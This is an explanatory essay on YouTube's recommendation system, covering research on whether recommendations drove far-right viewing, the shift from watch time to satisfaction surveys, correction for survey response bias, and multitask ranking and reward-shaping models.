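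Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collecting more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into four groups: large media outlets; the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose set of podcasters and academics who discuss controversial subjects; the Alt-lite, who deny being white supremacists but entertain related ideas; and the openly white supremacist Alt-right. They then followed people's comments from year to year.

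In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels but on none of the other channels in the study. Of those the researchers could still track a year later, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, with around 8% doing so once or twice and 3% to 4% more often. Among people who had commented only on media channels, around 4% had commented on Alt-right videos once or twice and less than 1% more often. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had at some point commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels.

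The 12% leaves out people who had stopped commenting on the channels in the study. The paper counts just over 60,000 people who moved to the Alt-right, about 5% of the original 1.25 million. Comments are also an imperfect record of viewing, because most viewers never comment. The researchers gave reasons for treating comments as signs of support, but some people comment to object.

The comments also don't show how anyone found the Alt-right videos. People who liked the Alt-lite were probably more likely to be interested in the Alt-right anyway. Most of the leading Alt-right channels existed by 2013, but the group posted little before 2016, so people could have become active on its channels later because it was posting more.

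Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied the recommender separately, by collecting more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos that January, so the data describe a later version of the system than the one Chaslot, Tufekci and Cain had encountered. Only 0.13% of the video recommendations from Alt-lite channels led to Alt-right channels. Alt-right channels were easier to reach through a separate feature that recommended whole channels. In a simulation that started from an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations at random, about one run in 25 reached an Alt-right channel.

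The recommendations were not personalized, which could matter a great deal. According to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), test accounts with no viewing history probably underestimate the problem, because the recommender has no record of their tastes to respond to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that they could learn little from their snapshot about the recommender's part in the earlier migration.

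The best evidence on viewers before 2019 comes from people's browsing records. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied how a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans used YouTube and other sites from January 2016 to December 2019. Three of those four years came before the demotion. Viewers of far-right videos were more engaged than average, but they were a small and stable share of the people who watched news. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing. People's YouTube viewing seemed to reflect political preferences that also showed in the rest of their browsing.

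Most far-right viewing began with a search, an outside link or the home page rather than a chain of recommendations, according to the summary of this research in *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022). This is strong evidence against the idea that viewers moved toward extremism by clicking one suggestion after another, but weaker evidence that recommendations didn't matter, because the home page consists largely of recommendations. If YouTube puts a far-right video there after someone has watched a milder one, the visit counts as starting from the home page.

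Browsing records can't fully separate what people wanted from what YouTube offered them, as Brookings points out about studies of watch histories. The panel could also miss a rare effect. If recommendations radicalized one viewer in 10,000, a panel of 300,000 would include about 30 of them, too few to change the averages. At that rate, recommendations would have radicalized 200,000 of the two billion people who used YouTube each month in 2019.

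Defenders of YouTube often cite Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev's study against the critics. It found that the recommender favored mainstream media over radical or fringe channels. Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, group it with research that finds viewers reaching far-right videos mainly through their own searches. However, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026) treats the study as evidence about what people saw "post-2019". If the data come from after the demotion, the study can't rule out that the earlier system favored radical channels, and its result could even mean that the demotion worked.

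Together, the studies make it unlikely that recommendations before 2019 pushed large numbers of ordinary viewers toward the far right. They don't settle whether recommendations had this effect on a smaller group of viewers who, like Cain, were already curious or unhappy.

### Was watch time to blame?

To test the objective's effect, YouTube would have to show randomly chosen groups of users recommendations ranked by clicks, watch time or something else, then compare how many extreme videos each group saw. The company's own tests of watch time may have produced much of the necessary data, but it did not publish a breakdown by type of video.

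The timing doesn't show whether watch time was responsible either. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that views and comments on all three political groups' channels rose steeply from 2015, three years after the switch to watch time. The large media channels also grew. By then the campaign for the 2016 election had begun, and YouTube was introducing the neural networks that Covington and colleagues described. Roose pointed to another change, in April 2012, when YouTube let all creators earn money from ads. This gave more people a reason to make provocative videos, however YouTube ranked them.

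Roose's argument for blaming watch time is that many right-wing creators already made long video essays or filmed their podcasts, which could keep people watching for an hour. If so, long videos with milder content should have gained too, as recordings of video games did after 2012. The view counts that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected are consistent with this. The largest Alt-right channel had 62 million views, while PowerfulJRE, which carries Joe Rogan's very long conversations, and Vox, a conventional news outlet, each had about a billion. Watch time may have helped far-right videos because they were long rather than because they were extreme.

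The New York Times article also blamed Reinforce, the reinforcement-learning system from the previous section. In a talk in February 2019, Minmin Chen of Google said that it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar videos. She called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years. A company spokesman disputed that and said the system was meant to reduce a bias toward popular videos. Chen's remark shows that engineers wanted to broaden what people watched, but not that they made what people watched more extreme. If the launch fell within the two years before her talk, it came too late to explain Cain's move to the right, which was complete by November 2016.

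The case against watch time as a company goal is stronger than the case against its use in the ranking formula. At a conference in 2017, an audience member asked Paul Covington how engineers decide what their algorithms should aim for. He replied, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric", and said the engineers then increase it. A former senior manager told Bergen that staff were "so in the weeds trying to hit our goals" that they may not have looked up. This focus on goals, along with the rule that changes likely to reduce viewing needed company-wide agreement, could explain why YouTube was slow to demote harmful videos, even if watch time had not made them popular.

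Watch time also fails to detect false claims, extremist or not, because viewers who believe a claim have no reason to leave, though it can expose a misleading thumbnail. Asking viewers whether they were satisfied would not solve this. Goodrow conceded in his post for YouTube that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat.

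## Satisfaction surveys and the prediction of their answers

YouTube can count clicks and minutes watched without asking viewers anything, but it had to survey them to learn whether they were glad they had watched a video. It was doing so by 2016 at the latest, when Covington and colleagues mentioned survey answers in their paper.

### When the answers entered ranking

The best-documented date for this change is January 2017. That November, Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017) reported that since January YouTube had been using a "massive and ongoing user survey" to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, and promoting those videos. Reuters had interviewed Goodrow and Jim McFadden, the engineer whose work on suggestions had prompted the 2011 argument about watch time.

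Other sources are vaguer about the dates. YouTube (2019) wrote in a January post that "a few years ago" it had responded to misleading titles by focusing on satisfaction instead of views, using measures that included surveys and "time well spent". This seems to merge the 2012 watch-time change with the later surveys. A question-and-answer piece from Think with Google, the company's site for marketers, cites a study from October 2017 and describes Google as "really starting to focus on user satisfaction", even for its algorithms. According to one history of YouTube, the company first measured satisfaction in 2015. These dates are compatible if YouTube collected survey answers for a year or two before it used them to rank videos.

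McFadden said the idea came to him after he watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but said "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this", according to a Reuters report carried in full by Arab News. He also worried that too many people felt they were wasting their evenings on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. Even with the surveys, YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, the report said.

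### The questions and the stars

In 2017, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version of the survey, users rated a video from the past week as one of the best, great, about average, poor, or one of the worst. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow described a scale of one to five stars. He wrote that YouTube asks viewers who give one or two stars why they rated the video so low, and asks those who give four or five what made it good, for example whether it was inspirational or meaningful. vidIQ's *YouTube algorithm loves these video metrics* mentions "life-changing" as another option, and quotes Rachel Alves, a YouTube product manager, as saying that the company serves millions of surveys a month.

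YouTube uses the ratings to calculate "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. Time spent on three-star videos doesn't count. YouTube has not explained the cutoff, but it fits the purpose of the survey. If three stars mean roughly what "about average" meant in 2017, the cutoff excludes the passable clips that McFadden was worried about.

Suppose someone on YouTube watches 40 minutes of a talk show (which they rate three stars), 12 minutes of a cooking lesson (four stars) and 8 minutes of celebrity gossip (two stars). Their watch time is 60 minutes, but their valued watchtime is only the 12 minutes they spent on the cooking lesson.

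The cutoff discards some information, because raising a video's rating from two stars to three, or from four to five, doesn't increase its valued watchtime. Valued watchtime excludes time that viewers thought was badly spent, but it still counts minutes, so among videos that people like, it favors the longer ones. In Goodrow's bow-tie example, a viewer who gives the one-minute lesson five stars adds one minute of valued watchtime, while someone who watches seven minutes of the jokes and gives them four stars adds seven.

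YouTube already collected likes, dislikes and subscriptions, but people use these buttons in very different ways. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodrow said that YouTube had asked some regular viewers why they never subscribed to the channels they watched, and they answered that they couldn't afford to, although subscribing is free. Others subscribed to channels they never watched, to give the creator "a high five". He said that likes and dislikes predict satisfaction, but not perfectly. For this reason, YouTube reduced the emphasis on likes and dislikes when it added survey answers to its ranking in 2017.

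Likes and dislikes still matter. According to AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates*, Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said in September 2026 that watch time can matter more on televisions, while likes and dislikes can be more informative on phones.

### Equal viewing, different ratings

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues tested whether people always watch good videos to the end and abandon bad ones, which would make surveys unnecessary. For more than two million interactions, they compared users' ratings from one to five with the completion ratio, the share of each item that people watched.

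The paper does not name the platform, and neither does an earlier one by several of the same engineers, discussed below. Both teams worked at Google and describe a survey that closely matches YouTube's, so the figures very probably come from YouTube.

Higher ratings went with higher completion. According to Search Engine Journal, Goodrow had also told creators in 2021 that people tend to be more satisfied if they watch a larger share of a video. But completion varied widely within each rating, and interactions with about the same completion ratio had quite different ratings, so predictions of satisfaction based only on completion would often be wrong.

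In an interview quoted by OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, Beaupré gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching in the hope of a payoff that never comes. That viewer may finish the video and give it one star. One can also imagine the opposite case, in which someone who needs one step of a long bicycle repair tutorial watches a tenth of it, fixes the bicycle and gives the video five stars.

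Some of the variation in ratings is noise rather than information that watch time misses. The same person might give a video three stars on Monday and four on Thursday, and some people rate more generously than others. The paper's comparison shows that completion is a poor substitute for a rating. It doesn't separate this noise from real differences in satisfaction, so it doesn't show that a single rating is a precise measure.

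### One rating for thousands of views

Surveys interrupt people who came to watch videos, so YouTube can't send one after every viewing. People answer about 2% of the surveys they get, and only about one interaction in thousands has a rating.

If viewers rated one viewing in 3,000, someone who watches ten videos a day would rate about one a year. With a 2% response rate, YouTube would have to show a survey after one viewing in 60 to get that many answers, and it would have needed around 100 million surveys to collect the two million rated interactions.

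One rating a year is far too little data for choosing a person's next video. The recommender needs an estimate of their satisfaction with every video it might show them, including videos that nobody has rated. A satisfaction model supplies these estimates by predicting how the viewer would rate each video if YouTube asked and they answered.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues describe one such model in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). The model's inputs include the viewer's recent activity, favorite topics and location, the video's topic, age and popularity, and the device and time of day. A neural network combines them and predicts either the viewer's star rating or the probability that the rating would be above some threshold. The network can't be too large, because there are so few ratings that a large one could memorize them instead of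 learning a pattern that applies to other viewers.

The ranking system combines the predicted ratings with its other predictions, and later models also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Who answers

The engineers found that the small sample of viewers who answered the surveys was not representative. Response rates rose steadily with satisfaction, on a graph whose scale runs from 1% to 3.5%. Satisfied viewers were therefore overrepresented in the training data, and most ratings were favorable.

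A person who ignores a survey leaves no rating, so it is unclear how this graph was drawn. Its points are probably averages for groups of surveys, because the horizontal scale runs from about 3.75 to 4.75 stars and individual viewers can only give whole numbers. If so, the graph shows that groups with higher average ratings have higher response rates. It doesn't show whether happy viewers within a group answer more often than unhappy ones, which matters a great deal for the correction.

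The paper explains the bias with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. When YouTube shows a survey, the viewer decides whether to respond, and YouTube sees a rating only if they do. Other factors, labeled Z, affect both the decision and the rating. Someone who loves jazz, for example, might be more likely both to answer a question about a jazz video and to give the video five stars.

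If everyone answered the surveys, the ratings would represent all viewers. In the notation of causal inference, making everyone answer is do(respond = 1), where "do" means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. This would remove the arrow from Z to the decision to answer. YouTube can't force people to answer, so the engineers used inverse propensity weighting, a standard method in survey research.

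### Counting the quiet viewers more

A propensity is the probability that a person with given characteristics answers a survey. The method gives each answer a weight of one divided by its propensity, so that answers from people who rarely respond count for more. The satisfaction model then minimizes a weighted error:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(s, ŝ) / P(answer | x)

Here s is the actual rating, ŝ is the model's prediction, ℓ measures the error between them, and x is all the information the model has about the viewer, the video and the situation. The sum covers only answered surveys.

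For example, YouTube might show 10,000 surveys to each of two groups of viewers that the model can tell apart, perhaps because one uses phones and the other uses televisions. If everyone in the first group is satisfied and 3% answer, while everyone in the second is dissatisfied and 1% answer, YouTube receives 300 favorable answers and 100 unfavorable ones. That makes 75% of the answers favorable, although only half of the viewers are satisfied. With weighting, each favorable answer counts as about 33.3 and each unfavorable one as 100, so both totals come to 10,000 and the estimate is 50%.

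A small network trained on few ratings needs the weights because it can't fit every group equally well. Without them, it makes its largest errors on the groups that seldom answer, since those errors add little to the total. With enough data, a model that can tell the groups apart would not need the weights, because it would learn to predict satisfaction for one group and dissatisfaction for the other.

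To estimate the propensities, the engineers extended the satisfaction model into a network with two outputs, or heads. Both heads use the same numerical descriptions of the viewer, the video and the situation, but each has its own layers. One head predicts the rating and trains on answered surveys. The other predicts whether the viewer will answer, and can train on every survey YouTube showed. The two train at the same time, and the second head's predictions supply the weights for the first.

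With a 2% response rate, the second head's training data contains 49 ignored surveys for every answered one, which makes the head hard to train. The engineers therefore discarded enough ignored surveys to make the two kinds equally common. The network learned faster and more accurately, but its predictions were much too high, so the engineers scaled them down to match the original data. The usual method is to divide the odds by 49. If the network predicts a 60% chance of an answer in the balanced data, the odds are 1.5. Dividing by 49 gives odds of about 0.031, which is a chance of about 3% in the original data.

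Very small propensities cause a different problem. A viewer with a 0.2% chance of answering gets a weight of 500, so one eccentric rating could distort the model. The engineers limited the weights to between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, all weights would fall between 33 and 100. The viewer with a 0.2% chance would get a weight of 100 instead of 500, so the model would count such viewers at a fifth of their actual number. Half of the predictions lie outside these percentiles, so the limits make the model more stable but remove a good part of the correction.

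### What the tests found

The first test used past survey answers. The weighted model predicted ratings more accurately than the old model for viewers who were unlikely to answer surveys, and at least as accurately for the others.

Christakopoulou and colleagues then compared the two models in a live A/B test. What they call "unsatisfying engagement" fell significantly overall with the weighted model, but they did not publish by how much. Their graph of the change divides users into six groups by response rate. Unsatisfying engagement fell most in the group that answered least often (below 0.84%) and rose slightly in the group that answered most often (2.6% to 4.8%).

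A method that gives more weight to viewers who rarely answer surveys should produce this pattern. But the engineers formed the groups by sorting users at random and then measuring how often each group had answered. Random groups should have similar response rates, so some of the difference between them is probably due to chance, and the overall decrease is better evidence.

The paper also doesn't define unsatisfying engagement. If the measure relies on survey answers, it includes only people who answered under each system, so the test still leaves out the viewers the method is meant to represent.

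### When the rating itself affects who answers

Inverse propensity weighting works only if the model's inputs account for the connection between answering and satisfaction. The phone and television viewers meet this condition because everyone in a group has the same opinion and the same chance of answering. Suppose instead that the model's inputs are the same for satisfied and dissatisfied viewers, who use the same devices, like the same topics and watch at the same times, but the satisfied ones are still three times as likely to answer.

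| | Groups the model can tell apart | Groups that look identical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from 10,000 satisfied viewers | 300 | 300 |
| Answers from 10,000 dissatisfied viewers | 100 | 100 |
| Satisfied share of raw answers | 75% | 75% |
| Predicted chance of answering | 3% and 1% | 2% for everyone |
| Weights | 33.3 and 100 | 50 for everyone |
| Satisfied share after weighting | 50% | 75% |

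In the second case, every answer gets the same weight and all of the bias remains. The raw answers are the same in both cases, so YouTube can't tell from them which case applies.

YouTube's check against held-back answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. In the second case, a model that predicts 75% satisfaction would match the held-back answers perfectly but still be wrong about viewers as a whole.

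How much this harms the recommendations depends on whether the bias differs between videos. Let q be the true share of satisfied viewers, and let k be how many times as likely they are to answer as dissatisfied viewers. The share of favorable answers is then:

qk / (qk + 1 − q)

If k is the same for every video, this formula exaggerates satisfaction but keeps the videos in the right order. If k varies, the order can change. For example, a comedy clip might satisfy 60% of its viewers, with satisfied and dissatisfied viewers equally likely to answer, while a lecture satisfies 50%, with satisfied viewers three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. The lecture would then rank higher, with 75% favorable answers to the clip's 60%.

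YouTube could estimate k by offering a random sample of viewers a small payment to answer, then comparing their ratings with those from the usual survey. Many more people would respond, though probably not all. The published papers don't report such an experiment.

### Regret and false beliefs

Even if everyone answered honestly, the results would depend on how long after viewing the survey was sent. Goodrow told Fridman about a night when he flicked through television channels and ended up watching *Under Siege 2*. Asked the next day, he said, he would have wished he had gone to bed or read a book. YouTube's survey can catch this kind of regret because, by his account, it asks people the day after they watch. But some regrets take longer to form, and a viewer may give five stars to a confident video about investing, then change their mind after losing money on its advice.

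Viewers also rate only one video at a time in the survey. Someone could give four stars to each of fifteen short clips and still wish they had stopped after the third, yet all fifteen would count as valued watchtime. In his 2026 testimony, Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep because of YouTube, and said this was why the company had added viewing timers and prompts to take breaks, according to The Straits Times. Those features address how long someone watches in one sitting, which ratings of individual videos can't measure.

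A rating also cannot show whether a recommender has changed somebody's tastes for the worse. The hypothetical viewer in the earlier section who gradually came to prefer video games to cooking would rate the game videos by her new tastes, and might give every one of them five stars.

Viewers can also be pleased with a video because they don't know it is false. When Reuters asked about this in 2017, YouTube executives acknowledged that the survey could help spread misinformation. If a viewer said that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best they had seen that week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said the company would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

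Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told Reuters that "users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth". The survey supports his point, since YouTube uses it to ask viewers whether they liked a video, not whether it was accurate. Since 2019, YouTube has had a rule that demotes some misleading videos even when it predicts that viewers will be satisfied with them.

### Telling YouTube to stop

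Viewers can also express dissatisfaction without a survey. Each suggestion on the home page has a menu with "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel", and YouTube lists both among the main signals its recommender uses. Outside researchers can test these buttons but can't see the survey data.

For a 2021 project on unwanted recommendations, the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected volunteers' reports of videos they regretted watching. These reports show what kinds of videos people regret, but not how common such videos are, because volunteers choose what to report.

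In an experiment for Mozilla's 2022 study, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video. When they clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each user. Later suggestions were least like the rejected video when the extension pressed "Don't recommend channel". In surveys and interviews, participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective and said that getting results took sustained effort.

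Viewers also explained why they had watched videos they didn't want recommended again. Some were guilty pleasures, some had misleading thumbnails, and some they had clicked by accident. In all three cases, YouTube records a click and perhaps several minutes of viewing, so the model has to use other evidence to predict that the viewer would have given the video a low rating.

Mozilla studied real users, so it couldn't isolate the buttons' effect on a particular topic. Someone might, for example, reject a video and then watch three others like it. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used automated accounts instead in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each account first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics: the Alt-Right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the political right. That topic then took up more of the account's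 home page, though never more than half.

Each account then used a single method to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. Some clicked "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on home-page suggestions. Others disliked videos, deleted them from the watch history or watched neutral news. A control group only refreshed the page. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted suggestions on average.

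This conflicts with Mozilla's result, but Liu and colleagues counted how many suggestions came from a fixed list of channels, while Mozilla measured how closely new suggestions resembled the rejected ones. The automated accounts also rejected one video after another without watching anything new in between, which few people would do. The 88% is therefore closer to what a very persistent user could achieve than to what a typical user gets from a few clicks.

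None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, which fits YouTube's statement that the current video is the main signal for them. Someone who clears a topic from the home page can therefore still see it in the Up Next panel.

The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted suggestions, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. They thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, contrary to the experiment with automated accounts. Because many viewers don't know about "Not interested", YouTube can't assume that those who never press it are content with what they see.

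## Satisfaction inside the ranking models, 2019 to 2026

Once YouTube could predict how viewers would rate a video, its engineers had to combine that prediction with their existing predictions of clicks and minutes watched. The ranking network that Covington and colleagues described in 2016 produced one number for each candidate video, an estimate of minutes watched. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a model that produced several numbers for each candidate when ranking the suggestions beside a playing video.

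The newer model takes a few hundred candidate videos and predicts how the viewer would respond to each. The engineers classed clicks and time spent watching as "engagement", and likes, ratings and dismissals (requests to remove a suggestion) as "satisfaction". The model estimates the probability of each yes-or-no response, such as a like, and estimates amounts for minutes watched and ratings.

### One score from several predictions

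To put the candidates in order, the system multiplied the predictions together, with a weight for each. Zhao and colleagues did not print the formula, but the usual way to weight a product is with exponents:

score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …

Here each s is a prediction and each w is its weight. In this invented example, the click and the minutes have a weight of one, and only the weight of the rating changes:

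| | Video A | Video B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a click | 10% | 8% |
| Minutes per click | 6 | 6 |
| Predicted rating | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Score if the rating's weight is 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Score if the rating's weight is 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Score if the rating's weight is 1 | 1.92 | 2.11 |

Video B moves ahead when the weight passes about 0.7. Zhao and colleagues tuned the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. When a new weight improves one but worsens the other, somebody has to decide how much viewing a gain in satisfaction is worth, and the paper gives no rule for that decision.

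### Predictions that conflict

One network can make all these predictions using mostly the same layers, which saves computation. Sharing layers also helps predict ratings, which are scarce, because the layers can learn about viewers and videos from the far more numerous clicks. But sharing makes predictions worse when two responses are only weakly related. For example, a lurid thumbnail makes a click more likely and may make a high rating less likely, but both predictions depend on the same layers.

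The engineers' solution was a mixture of experts. The experts are small networks that all receive the same input x, a numerical summary of the viewer, the video and the situation. Each prediction k has its own gate, which gives the experts weights that add up to one:

fᵏ(x) = Σ gᵢᵏ(x) × fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢᵏ(x) is the weight that gate k gives it. With three experts, the gate for clicks might use weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gate for ratings 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Training adjusts the gates along with the experts, so nobody has to decide in advance which predictions should share experts. In the trained model, the satisfaction predictions relied heavily on a few experts, while some of the engagement predictions shared several.

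When training was spread over many machines, there was also a 20% chance that a gate would stop using most of its experts. The engineers prevented this by switching off each expert at random with a 10% probability during training.

They then compared the two designs on YouTube. Engagement in this table is time spent on recommended videos, and satisfaction comes from survey ratings:

| Network | Multiplications (millions) | Engagement | Satisfaction |
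| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared layers | 3.7 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Four experts | 3.7 | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 | +0.45% | +3.07% |

With the same amount of computation, the network with experts improved both viewing time and satisfaction survey scores. More accurate predictions can help with both, so the gain in satisfaction didn't require giving up viewing time. Satisfaction may have gained more because the old network was especially bad at predicting ratings, but percentage gains in viewing time and survey scores aren't really comparable. The table has no margins of error.

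### Clicks that come from the position

People click on the first suggestion partly because it is first. A model trained on those clicks will overrate that video and rank it first again, and the new clicks will seem to confirm the ranking.

The engineers added a second, much smaller network whose only inputs are things like the suggestion's position and the viewer's device. During training, YouTube adds the smaller network's output to the main network's estimate of the log odds of a click, and fits the sum to whether the viewer clicked. When YouTube ranks videos for a live page, it leaves the position blank.

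Suppose first place doubles the odds of a click. A video in first place gets clicks from 10% of viewers, which is odds of 1 to 9. Without the advantage of its position, its odds would be 1 to 18, or a click rate of about 5.3%. A video in fifth place with a 7% click rate is therefore more attractive, despite its lower raw rate.

This correction raised engagement by 0.24%. Giving the main network the position as another input lowered engagement by 0.07%, and a third method, which penalized the main network for containing information about position, changed it by 0.01%. The published comparison doesn't cover satisfaction. The correction also can't perfectly separate position from quality, because the old system usually put better videos higher and the small network may attribute some of their quality to their position.

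YouTube continued to use ranking models that made several predictions. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) is about one whose training could break down, with errors growing instead of shrinking. This risk increased as the models became larger.

### Engagement multiplied by satisfaction

Predicted satisfaction also found its way into candidate generation. The REINFORCE generator of 2019 learned from a reward that reflected engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward to:

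reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

The second factor is the estimated probability that the viewer would give the video four or five stars. The paper on this method appeared at a conference in 2025, but *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had already described the same method and results for a workshop. They posted that text in 2022.

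The satisfaction model is an extra part of the generator. It uses the numerical descriptions of viewers and videos that the generator has learned from billions of ordinary viewings, which partly makes up for the shortage of survey answers. The engineers prevented the satisfaction model from changing those descriptions, because it learns from so few answers. They also trained the generator on engagement alone until the satisfaction model was good enough to use.

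Most survey answers were favorable, so a poor model could score well by predicting that everybody is satisfied. Giving each unfavorable answer three or five times the weight of a favorable one worked best, and the engineers then rescaled the predictions to match the real proportion of favorable answers.

They also tested which information helped predict the answer. The time a viewer spent on a video predicted it less well than the video's identity did. More surprisingly, the viewer's history and situation alone predicted it as well as all the model's information about the video. A good part of the difference between high and low ratings therefore seems to depend on who is watching and when.

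Multiplying engagement by the probability reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. In the version that worked best, the reward is engagement times the probability if the probability is above 0.75, and zero otherwise.

The paper doesn't define engagement exactly. If it means minutes watched, three invented videos would get these rewards:

| Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Minutes × satisfaction | Reward with the threshold |
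| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

The third column multiplies minutes by the chance of four or five stars, which gives the valued watchtime that YouTube can expect from the viewing. By that measure, the 20-minute video is worth more than twice as much as the 6-minute one. The threshold reverses their order, so the reward that did best is not an estimate of valued watchtime. The engineers say the generator's reward must clearly favor highly satisfying videos. Multiplying by 0.9 instead of 0.7 makes too little difference when minutes vary so much more.

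Among videos above the threshold, the reward still depends mostly on watch time. Their predicted satisfaction ranges only from 0.75 to 1, so it can raise the reward by at most a third. Even with a predicted satisfaction of 1, the 6-minute video would have a reward of 6, compared with 45.6 for an hour-long video that barely qualified.

Near the threshold, a small error in the estimate can change the reward a lot. If the estimate for the 20-minute video rises from 0.70 to 0.76, its reward jumps from 0 to 15.2. Because ratings depend so much on the person, some viewers' estimates may also fall below the threshold for almost everything they watch. The generator would then learn hardly anything from their viewing, even if they liked some videos much more than others.

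### A test scored by another model

The engineers ran the new generator for over a month on a fixed group of users and compared it with a generator that learned from engagement alone:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
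| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows are the main result, and they use predicted ratings rather than viewers' actual survey answers. Those answers cover so few viewings that the engineers used a second model to predict a rating for everything people watched, then combined its predictions with measured engagement. A rise of 0.23% means that people spent more of their time on videos the model predicted they would rate highly.

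The second model has different inputs and a different design from the one in the reward, so the two should not make all the same mistakes. But both learn from people who answer surveys, so any response bias the engineers failed to correct would affect both. The reward may also have been adjusted to suit the metric. Predicting the chance of a good rating worked better in live tests than predicting the number of stars, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suggested this was because the metric's model had been trained in a similar way.

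The other rows are more independent. Real survey answers moved in the right direction, and so did likes, dislikes and dismissals, which the satisfaction model had not used. Only a minority of viewers take these actions, but an error in a survey model would not easily explain a 3% fall in dismissals. The results don't include total viewing time, so they don't show whether the improvement reduced it.

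The reward-shaping paper describes its setting only as a large commercial platform. The link to YouTube comes from Wu and colleagues' paper on the Learned Ranking Function, the small model that combines the predictions into a score. They deployed the function on YouTube and define its main metric by citing the section of the reward-shaping paper that describes the month-long test. They also use a similar measure as the function's reward.

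### What a click adds

Before the Learned Ranking Function, YouTube ranked videos with a formula engineers had designed. By then, software set the formula's weights through Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings to try. Every new prediction added another weight to search for. The Learned Ranking Function replaced the formula with networks that have only about 10,000 adjustable numbers in total. They learn continuously from the last few days of viewing in a small share of YouTube's traffic, such as 1%.

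It assumes that a viewer goes down the list one suggestion at a time. At each one, the viewer clicks, leaves the list or moves on to the next. Under this assumption, the best order for a single objective comes from sorting the videos by:

score = p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

The fraction is the chance that the viewer clicks, given that they either click or leave. It favors a video that few people click on but that almost never makes anyone leave.

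The lift is the future reward expected after a click minus the future reward expected if the viewer leaves the list. Earlier work on ranking whole lists usually assumed the reward after leaving was zero. But someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may still find videos they enjoy on YouTube through the home page or search.

For example, a viewer has just finished a tutorial on bicycle brakes. If she leaves the list, she will probably open the home page and watch 12 minutes of videos she likes. The list has two candidates:

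| | Another brake tutorial | Restoring a bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a click when she reaches it | 8% | 5% |
| Chance that she leaves | 2% | 5% |
| Click fraction | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Satisfied minutes expected after a click | 15 | 20 |
| Score if leaving counts as zero | 12 | 10 |
| Lift over the 12 minutes | 3 | 8 |
| Score with the lift | 2.4 | 4.0 |

If leaving counts as zero, the tutorial ranks first because she is more likely to click on it, but most of the 15 minutes that follow would have happened anyway. Ranking by the lift puts the restoration video first, although it is riskier. The 12 minutes are the same for every video on her list, so subtracting them wouldn't change the order if she were equally likely to click on both videos. Subtracting them makes the click itself count for less relative to what it leads to.

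For the bicycle enthusiasts who would have watched for 14 minutes anyway, the lift is an attempt to estimate those minutes and subtract them.

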